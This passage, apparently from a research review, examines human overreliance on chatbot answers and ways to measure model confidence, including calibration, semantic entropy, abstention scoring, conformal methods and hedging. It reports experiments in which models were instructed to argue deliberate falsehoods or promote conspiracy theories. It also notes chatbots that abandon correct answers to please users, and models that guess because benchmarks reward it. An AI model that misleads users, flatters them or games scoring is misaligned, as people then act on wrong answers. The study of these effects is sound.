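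Yazan (2026) found that people relied on a chatbot's wrong answers even when they could also search the web. A warm style made them agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of context, which wastes effort, while others trusted the chatbot by default, which lets errors through.

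Having access to an AI's answer makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. They designed difficult questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people followed the AI less and declined more, but still far less often than people without it.

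The drop in accuracy is unsurprising because the researchers made sure the advice was wrong. On ordinary questions, it would often have helped. The loss of "I don't know" responses matters more for everyday use. People who doubt their own knowledge have a good reason to check an answer, and the advice seems to have removed that doubt without giving them better grounds for confidence.

### Learning from a track record

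People who use the same assistant repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

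In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which side to argue and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could see how much its record affected whether people followed its advice. Depending on the experiment, participants either learned the correct answer after each conversation or received no feedback.

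The table gives the share of participants who adopted the advisor's answer to the last question.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
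| 4, AI advisor | Participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Participant confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, people followed a previously helpful advisor 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people relied no less on an advisor that had given four wrong answers in a row: they followed it 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be chance.

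The 67% also shows a limit of feedback. Those participants had correctly learned that the advisor was reliable, but most of them then let it persuade them to abandon a right answer they had been almost certain of. In Lee and See's terms, feedback had improved the calibration of their trust but gave them no resolution from one answer to the next. The final scores in Experiment 1 show the same weakness. Participants were right on the last question 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% of the time after it, whereas anyone who followed the advisor only when it was right would have had a perfect score.

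People would also learn more slowly from feedback on a real assistant. It's easy to tell an advisor that is always right from one that is always wrong, but a system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. A user who checked all 20 might reasonably think it was right 99% of the time. Gans also finds, in theoretical work on jagged AI, that users learn slowly from experience.

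Across the experiments, people's reliance on the AI mostly started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors. In Experiment 4, when the advisor was GPT-5, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation.

Some participants noticed that an advisor was poor and followed it anyway. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, people thought the helpful advisor was wrong less often than the unhelpful one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed both about equally. In Experiment 1, people who knew that their advisor had been wrong every time rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them. They had been unsure of their own answer, so even a bad advisor may have seemed better than none.

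### Does a true argument sound better?

Experiment 3 also included people who saw only a hint giving the advisor's answer, without any argument. On the last question, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. As with the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested, supporting text made a wrong answer more convincing.

Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the advisor's record couldn't distort the comparison, and found that the AI was not much more persuasive when it was right. It persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. Being persuaded therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.14, which would raise a 90% chance to 91%.

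The average obscures a difference between people who were confident in their own answer beforehand and people who were unsure. The AI had an advantage when its claim was true of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Conversation seems to help people catch a false claim when they already have firm beliefs to test it against, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

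Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that truth had no consistent advantage when models argued for or against conspiracy theories. The models talked with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about the theories, and moved average belief substantially in both directions. Arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, but participants rated the models as more informative when they promoted one. The best protection came from the models. An instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the false arguments, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

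In experiments by Jones and colleagues, arguing with AI advisors exposed a few false answers. The advisors gave up their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. A concession was therefore strong evidence that the answer was wrong. But nearly half of the concessions concerned a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so an advisor's refusal to concede was little evidence that its answer was right. An ordinary chatbot may also abandon a right answer to please the user, which would weaken even the evidence from a concession.

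### Human advisors, and how far the results extend

In Experiment 4, participants had either GPT-5 or another participant as an advisor, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human's answer 65% of the time. On the last question, a good record made people much more likely to choose the AI's answer (90% against 55%) but only slightly more likely to choose a human's (51% against 45%).

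This doesn't show that people prefer advice from machines. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their advisor was a human or an AI. Almost everyone with an AI advisor guessed correctly, while those with a human guessed no better than chance, and participants' guesses made no clear difference to how often they followed the advice. The human advisors were also not experts. The researchers assigned them a side at random, their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer. One wrote that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". People may not believe an advisor like that even when the advisor is right. A comparison with doctors or accountants advising on their own subject could give quite different results.

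The high rates of persuasion probably overstate the effect in everyday use. The researchers chose hard questions, and 90 students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and the results of Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people with something at stake would have been more careful. The first three experiments used students at one university, and everyone had only five short conversations. Above all, the models argued to persuade, sometimes with deliberate falsehoods, whereas an ordinary assistant's mistakes are usually accidental.

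A bad advisor's mistakes are also less obvious when there are only two options to choose from. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people estimated the dates of historical events and recognized poor advisors without feedback. One possible reason is that a very bad guess, such as 1450 for the US Constitution, shows that the advisor is unreliable. Chatbots can also make such errors when answering open questions, so users may learn more from those answers than these experiments suggest. But a good assistant makes few mistakes, and even fewer absurd ones.

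### When does ordinary use provide feedback?

Users seldom get the prompt, reliable corrections that helped participants in these experiments. As Jones and colleagues point out, people usually ask about things they don't know, so they can't grade the answers themselves. The results of advice about diet, money or a career may take years to appear, and even then it may be hard to tell what caused them. An employer, for example, can reject an application for many reasons besides a bad cover letter. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

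The feedback that users do get is also likely to make a system seem more reliable than it is. Someone who copies a wrong date from a chatbot into a report may never discover the error, and will remember the chatbot as having been right. People who check only the answers that look odd will catch clumsy errors and miss plausible ones.

Programming is an exception. A crash reveals an error at once, and a good set of tests can catch many errors that don't cause a crash. Even so, a payroll program can run without an error message and still round every salary the wrong way. Some mathematical answers are easier to check completely. If a model states that 8,633 is 89 × 97, a user can check it with one multiplication, though finding the factors would have taken longer.

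When users can check an answer, they barely need to trust the model. A model's good record matters more when users extend it to answers they can't check, but this is risky because models can be good at one task and bad at another. A programmer who has learned a lot about a model's coding by watching its code work all day still knows very little about how well it understands employment law.

### How far does knowledge of the subject help?

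People who considered themselves knowledgeable in a subject were no better at judging answers in it. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate how well they would do on similar exam questions in each subject. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half right had a discrimination score of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and the difference could be chance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability did answer more of the questions correctly, but the AI persuaded them just as often. People who liked effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, and the AI's success fell by about four percentage points for each standard deviation by which they scored higher on this trait.

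Neither study tested real experts, however. Only 3% of the self-ratings that Jones and colleagues collected were "advanced", and most of the people Steyvers and colleagues recruited had no special knowledge of the exam subjects. The Boston Consulting Group consultants whom GPT-4 misled were skilled professionals working in their own field, but they faced only one such task. These experiments leave largely untested how well a tax lawyer can spot a wrong answer about tax.

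Knowing the particular fact offers some protection. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer but were 50% confident in it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. But confidence alone is a poor guide, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who firmly know the right answer also usually don't need to ask.

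Partial knowledge is probably more useful in practice. A nurse who has forgotten the correct dose of a drug may still recognize that a chatbot's figure is ten times too high. But people with that kind of knowledge are much better at catching large errors than small ones, such as the near misses common in Humanity's First Exam.

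## Can the model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well, with discrimination scores of about 0.75 to 0.78. So a model contains information about its likely errors that readers don't get from its prose. Researchers extract this information by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words, by asking it to rate its confidence as a number, or by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

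### The probability of the words

A model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so a probability of 0.8 for the letter B can be read as 80% confidence in B.

Pretraining tends to make such probabilities well calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues explain why. In pretraining, the less probability the model gives to the text that actually came next, the larger its penalty. If it gave too much probability to some large group of continuations, scaling down the whole group's probabilities slightly would reduce the penalty, so training could still easily improve the model. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining,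 but less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good replies.

Most answers are sentences, and the probability of a sentence is harder to interpret. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls with length. If each token is 97% likely, a 20-token sentence has a probability of 54% and a 40-token sentence has 30%, even if they make the same claim. Probability is also split among different phrasings of the same answer. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a multiple-choice test in which two options are synonyms. A sensible model would split its probability between them and look unsure of both.

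Researchers usually correct for length with *perplexity*. If the *N* tokens of an answer have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ ).

Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and higher if the tokens were less expected. Because it averages over all the tokens, it can hide the one that matters. If a sentence has 20 tokens, of which 19 are 99% likely and the last, a date, is only 30% likely, its perplexity is 1.07. A sentence in which every token is 93% likely, because there are several natural ways to say the same thing, has almost the same perplexity, 1.08.

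Kapoor and colleagues tested this on an exam covering 57 subjects, with and without the answer options. With options, the probability the model gave its chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in stronger models. Without options, perplexity generally didn't predict whether an answer was right, and it did little better in stronger models.

Reasoning probably makes token probabilities even less useful. Once a model has written several paragraphs that end in "so he died in 1912", the final answer "1912" is almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. In any kind of answer, the probability measures how likely the model is to write the text, not whether the claim is true, so a popular misconception can score highly.

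### Asking for a number

A user can simply ask a chatbot how confident it is, and it will generate a figure such as "90%" in the same way as it generates everything else. Developers can avoid relying on a printed number by asking the model whether its answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P("True") / ( P("True") + P("False") ).

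If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has a probability of 0.2, the confidence is 75%. This avoids the problem of phrasing because the judgment is a single token.

A model's stated confidence may not match its actual accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues note that a model trained to imitate human writing may well imitate human overconfidence, since most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. When they asked open models from Meta and Mistral to state their confidence on the exam without answer options, the figures were poorly calibrated. More accurate models were no better calibrated, and their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better.

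Training helped more than prompting. The researchers trained models to predict whether an answer had been marked right or wrong. They used about 20,000 marked answers, but a thousand were enough to beat the methods that need no training. Calibration can improve with little change in discrimination. When they added a term that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, the average calibration error fell from 29.9% in their first attempt to 10.8%, but discrimination hardly changed (0.702 to 0.716).

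They also found that a model could learn to predict other models' errors without access to their internals. Some of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore be general knowledge about which questions are tricky and which answers look wrong. This also means one model can check another. But models from different developers often fail on the same question, and a checker is likely to miss an error it would have made too.

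### Asking several times

A model that is guessing often guesses differently each time. Researchers exploit this by sampling several answers to the same question and sorting them into groups with the same meaning. Another model usually does the sorting, by judging whether two answers imply each other. "He died in 1912" and "The year of his death was 1912" go into one group, so differences in wording no longer matter. If a share *q*₉ of the answers falls into group *g*, the *semantic entropy* is

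−Σ *q*₉ log *q*₉,

summed over the groups. It is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. Suppose that seven answers out of ten give 1912, two give 1921 and one gives 1910. The entropy is then 0.80, compared with 2.30 if all ten had been different. A simpler version, which Kapoor and colleagues used, takes the share itself as the confidence, so 1912 would get 70%.

Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and there are 45 pairs to compare. The result also depends on how much randomness the developer allows. If the model always picks its most probable token, it will give the same answer ten times, and the resulting 100% agreement won't indicate whether the answer is right.

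Sampling works well on the birthdays from the first section, where three attempts gave three different dates. It works much less well on errors that a model repeats. Kalai and colleagues asked the same model, DeepSeek-V3, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it always answered 2 or 3, never the correct answer, 1. It probably repeated the error because language models typically receive that word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. A related model that reasons before answering spelled the word out and got it right. False claims that were common in the training text can also cause repeated errors, and reasoning before answering may not help with those.

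Repeated errors limit how much unanimous answers can be trusted. In Humanity's First Exam, about half of the models' shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Some of those wrong answers probably differed from one another, so sampling would have caught them. But suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and that half of its 100 errors are identical every time. Even if all 900 right answers were unanimous, the unanimous group would also contain 50 wrong ones, so it would be 94.7% right. More generally, if a share *s* of the errors repeats, unanimity can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/*s*, however many samples are taken. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy means multiplying those odds by eleven, so no more than one error in eleven could repeat.

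### Scoring a confidence signal

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy that Steyvers and colleagues also reported. Each group of answers with similar confidence, called a bin, counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ |.

Their discrimination score is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). The curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that a user would accept at each cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

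Ten answers are enough to calculate both:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 20 points |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Replacing "90%" with "80%" and "60%" with "40%" would reduce the calibration error to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.71.

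On these measures, Kapoor and colleagues found that sampling could give good calibration but very weak discrimination, while asking for a number gave poor calibration but relatively good discrimination. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the methods may rank differently today. Published results for current models mostly concern accuracy. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks each model for a confidence score on all 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, a very hard exam, but the results it reports from that exam are accuracy figures.

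A good AUROC can also mislead a user with a strict standard. Suppose the earlier model, with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, could have either of two confidence signals. The first gives low confidence to half of the wrong answers and high confidence to everything else. The second gives high confidence to half of the right answers and low confidence to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. But the high-confidence answers are 94.7% right with the first signal and 100% right with the second, so a user who needs 95% can accept no answers with the first and 450 with the second. Agreement between samples resembles the first signal, because it exposes errors that vary between samples but leaves repeated errors among the answers that look safest.

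### Why models guess

A model could decline to give an answer when its probabilities show that the answer is doubtful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models tend to answer anyway because of both pretraining and post-training.

Their argument about pretraining starts from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are plausible but false. Any language model can take this test if it accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. For a well-calibrated model, and for questions with far more wrong answers than right ones, they prove that roughly

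error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

If the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, the model can judge whether a proposed date is right no better than a coin flip, and almost every date it produces will be wrong. The model isn't badly calibrated in this case. It may correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365 and then print one of them.

This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. But benchmarks give developers little reason to train models to say "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a decent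 answer containing a falsehood.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 70 right on average and outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure and gets 60.

The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, which the first section introduced, come from a confidence target *t*. A wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. At *t* = 0.9 the deduction is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth, on average,

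*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9.

That is 0 at 90% confidence and −1 at 80%, so answering pays only above the target, as it did for the user with *L* = 9 in the first section. The deduction reverses the ranking of the two models:

| Marking | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 70 | 60 |
| *t* = 0.5, deduct 1 | 40 | 60 |
| *t* = 0.9, deduct 9 | −200 | 60 |

Some human exams work similarly, including India's engineering entrance exam (the JEE) and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the target printed in the instructions because, without it, no single level of caution is right and each model would look best under some penalty. They also want the rule in the main benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little while developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

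A user could type such an instruction into a chatbot today. It probably wouldn't be enough, since the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 were told the penalties and still answered too often.

### What current models do when they don't know

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark maintained by Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers. Models answer short factual questions without search or other tools, and they are instructed to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). In one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

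If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains *a* times, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is thus the share of wrong answers among the responses that were *not* correct. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

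Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. It gave full answers to about 91 of every 100 questions, and about 13% of those answers were wrong (12/91). Of the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 57% (12/21), which is its hallucination rate.

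Google's Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Argon got 48% of the questions right. Its errors are therefore 4% of the remaining 52, or about 2 per 100 questions, and about 4% of the answers it gave were wrong. The same arithmetic works for two other leading models, and the last column shows what each would score with a deduction of 9 points:

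| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong among full answers | Net score | Score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 11% | 7% | 54 | +17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 50 | 4% | 4% | 46 | +29 |

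Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, yet a much smaller share of its answers are wrong, because it knows more. Older results show even more clearly that the hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to how many answers are wrong. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. But Haiku was right only 16% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5, and about 58% of Haiku's full answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

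The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If Fable replaced one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer, its rate would go from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%, so this improvement would slightly lower Fable's score on the index. A user deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know what share of the answers the model gives are wrong, and neither headline figure measures that.

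The net score deducts one point per error, so it suits a user for whom a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good. For that user, Fable is far ahead of Argon. The two tie when each error loses about 3 points, and anyone who needs more than roughly 76% confidence would do better with Argon, even though it leaves half of the questions without a full answer. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because the instructions call for confidence without specifying how much. Fable might have abstained more often if they had mentioned a deduction of 9 points per error.

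Argon's caution may also lower its accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon's accuracy on an earlier set of questions was 5 points below that of Google's previous large model. The gap could reflect less knowledge, or Argon may have withheld some answers that would have been right. The published figures don't show which, because nobody marks the answers a model doesn't give.

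How much a model guesses also depends on conditions unrelated to the user's need for accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of about 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high reasoning. Argon's rate was 15% on the September questions and 4% on the October set. For the October set, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous or erroneous ones, so Argon may have looked worse in September partly because some of the questions were faulty. Whatever the reason, a user who relied on the September figure would have overestimated the October rate.

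All of these error rates come from questions meant to be hard. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult enough. Fable is surely wrong much less than 13% of the time on ordinary questions, and a model that can search has other ways to avoid an error. Scores have also risen quickly. At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best had 4.8. The best score is now 67, even though the current questions are harder for most models.

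### Guarantees that hold on average

Abstention leaves the level of caution to the model. *Conformal methods*, a family of techniques from statistics, let a developer set an error rate in advance and then remove claims from each answer until the rate holds. They work as follows for a target of 90%:

1. The developer collects 99 questions like those that users will ask, has the model answer them, and splits every answer into separate claims.
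2. Some confidence signal, such as agreement between samples, gives each claim a score. People check which claims are true.
3. For each question, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. Removing every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
4. The developer sorts the 99 recorded scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. From then on, the system removes every claim that scores at or below it.

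This works because a new question can be treated as the hundredth in the set. If it is of the same kind as the others, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. So there is at least a 90% chance that this score falls at or below the cut-off, in which case the system removes every false claim. The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the quality of the confidence signal.

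A poor signal forces the cut-off up, so the system removes more true claims. If more than a tenth of the 99 answers contain a false claim on which all the samples agreed, the cut-off is the highest possible score, and the system removes everything. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the guarantee still holds. Because empty answers count towards the 90% target, the answers that people see can fall short of it. If the system returns nothing for 500 questions out of 1,000 and makes an error in 100 of the other 500, it meets the target, but only 80% of the answers with any content are free of error.

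The more serious limit is that the guarantee is an average over all questions. Imagine 1,000 questions of two kinds:

| Kind of question | Questions | Free of error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Unusual | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The system meets its guarantee exactly, but only on average across all questions. Errors on common questions are rare enough to offset the frequent errors on unusual ones. Someone who asks only unusual questions gets an error in 42% of the answers, and can't learn this from the guarantee.

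A developer can fix this by computing a separate cut-off for each kind of question, but that requires checking more questions. Under the procedure above, computing a cut-off takes at least 9 checked questions of each kind for a 90% target, 19 for a 95% target, and 99 for a 99% target. Useful cut-offs usually take many more. The developer also has to specify the kinds beforehand, and the guarantee no longer holds if the questions change or a new model replaces the old one.

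### Calibration for one user

Ordinary confidence labels have the same weakness. If a system put "90%" on all 1,000 of those answers, its expected calibration error would be zero, as with the uniform label in the first section's 100-answer example. But the label would be 32 points too high for unusual questions and 8 points too low for common ones. Here the two groups are kinds of question, so a user who knew these figures could act on them before reading the answer.

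To serve a single user, calibration has to hold within each kind of question that the user asks. For every stated confidence *x* and every such kind *k*,

P( right | confidence = *x*, kind = *k* ) ≈ *x*.

Knowing the overall mix of questions is a poor substitute for knowing which ones are unusual. If a share *m* of someone's questions is unusual, the average accuracy is 0.98 − 0.40*m*, which stays above 95% as long as *m* is below 7.5%. That person could accept every answer and do well on average, but still be wrong on about two in five of the unusual questions.

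Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different laboratories led in the six fields they tested, so the best model depended on the subject. This suggests that users would need separate figures for each subject. The results in earlier sections suggest that users would also need them for questions with and without pictures, and for different settings of the model's reasoning.

In practice, a developer can divide questions only so finely. A pregnant woman asking whether two medicines are safe together is asking a health question, a question about drug interactions, and a question about drug interactions in pregnancy. A model might be right 97% of the time on health questions and much less often on drug interactions in pregnancy, the group that matters to her and has the fewest checked answers. Nobody can measure calibration for her exact question, because a single case doesn't give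 a frequency. But a developer can publish figures for groups narrow enough to show the large differences, along with the number of checked answers behind each figure.

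## Does showing users the model's confidence help them?

Models can estimate their chance of being wrong better than readers can, so a developer might show users the estimate. Whether that helps depends on how well the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones and on how people respond to it. Some experiments attach expressions of doubt or confidence to answers at random. These expressions contain no information about whether an answer is right, so any change in behavior comes from how people react to them. Other experiments show a model's real confidence. If that doesn't help users as much as hoped, the cause could be a poor estimate or the way people used it.

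### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional search assistant but collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. For two groups, the researchers began a random half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). All participants could search the web. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

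| What participants saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nine points, almost entirely because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Even the most accurate group with an assistant did slightly worse than people without one, although people using an assistant that was wrong less than half of the time would have done better by comparison.

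The hedges seem to have helped by making people check answers, since they were random and couldn't have pointed to the errors. In the first-person group, people used their own web search for 34% of decisions on hedged answers, compared with 23% on unhedged ones. This group also did better than the no-hedge group on wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%), so the first-person wording may have made people warier of the assistant in general. Participants who saw this wording were more likely to attribute the doubt to the assistant's own limitations, while those who saw the impersonal wording more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

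The benefit of hedging also depended on how often the assistant was wrong. When an answer was right, an impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and when it was wrong, the hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. By these rough estimates, impersonal hedges improve accuracy overall only if at least 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, the figure is about 30%. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, hedging at random would therefore make its users less accurate. To help them, it would have to hedge wrong answers at about eight times the rate of right ones with first-person hedges, or fifteen times with impersonal ones.

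The wording of a model's confidence strongly affects how much people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", which most speakers would consider the same claim. All the figures are multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgments per phrase. Hedges had a much weaker effect in the medical experiment, where people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers came with an explanation and links, and some people will have agreed only after checking.

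### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count. Participants answered first, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw the plain advice. The other three saw one of these changes:

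- A disclaimer at the end reminded them to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The advice left out the final answer, so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

All three reduced overreliance in at least one setting, but mostly by making people follow less advice, whether right or wrong. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. The last column applies the same rates to a more accurate model, which gives right advice 900 times for every 100 times it is wrong.

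| Advice | Wrong advice followed, per 100 | Right advice rejected, per 100 | Right advice rejected, per 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 | 34 | 306 |
| With disclaimer | 44 | 29 | 261 |
| With highlighting | 38 | 48 | 432 |
| Final answer withheld | 37 | 42 | 378 |

With the more accurate model, highlighting would prevent 18 cases of overreliance and add 126 wrongful rejections. Using the first section's terms, with *B* = 1, this is worthwhile only if *L* is above 7. Rejecting more answers at random would be worthwhile if *L* were above 9, so highlighting did only a little better than that. The increase in wrongful rejections could be due to chance.

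The disclaimer looks best in the table because it reduced both kinds of mistake. It was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested this ratio twelve times across the two tasks, and one result this strong (*p* = 0.04) could easily occur by chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of this kind and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, but an experiment with four questions can't test for this.

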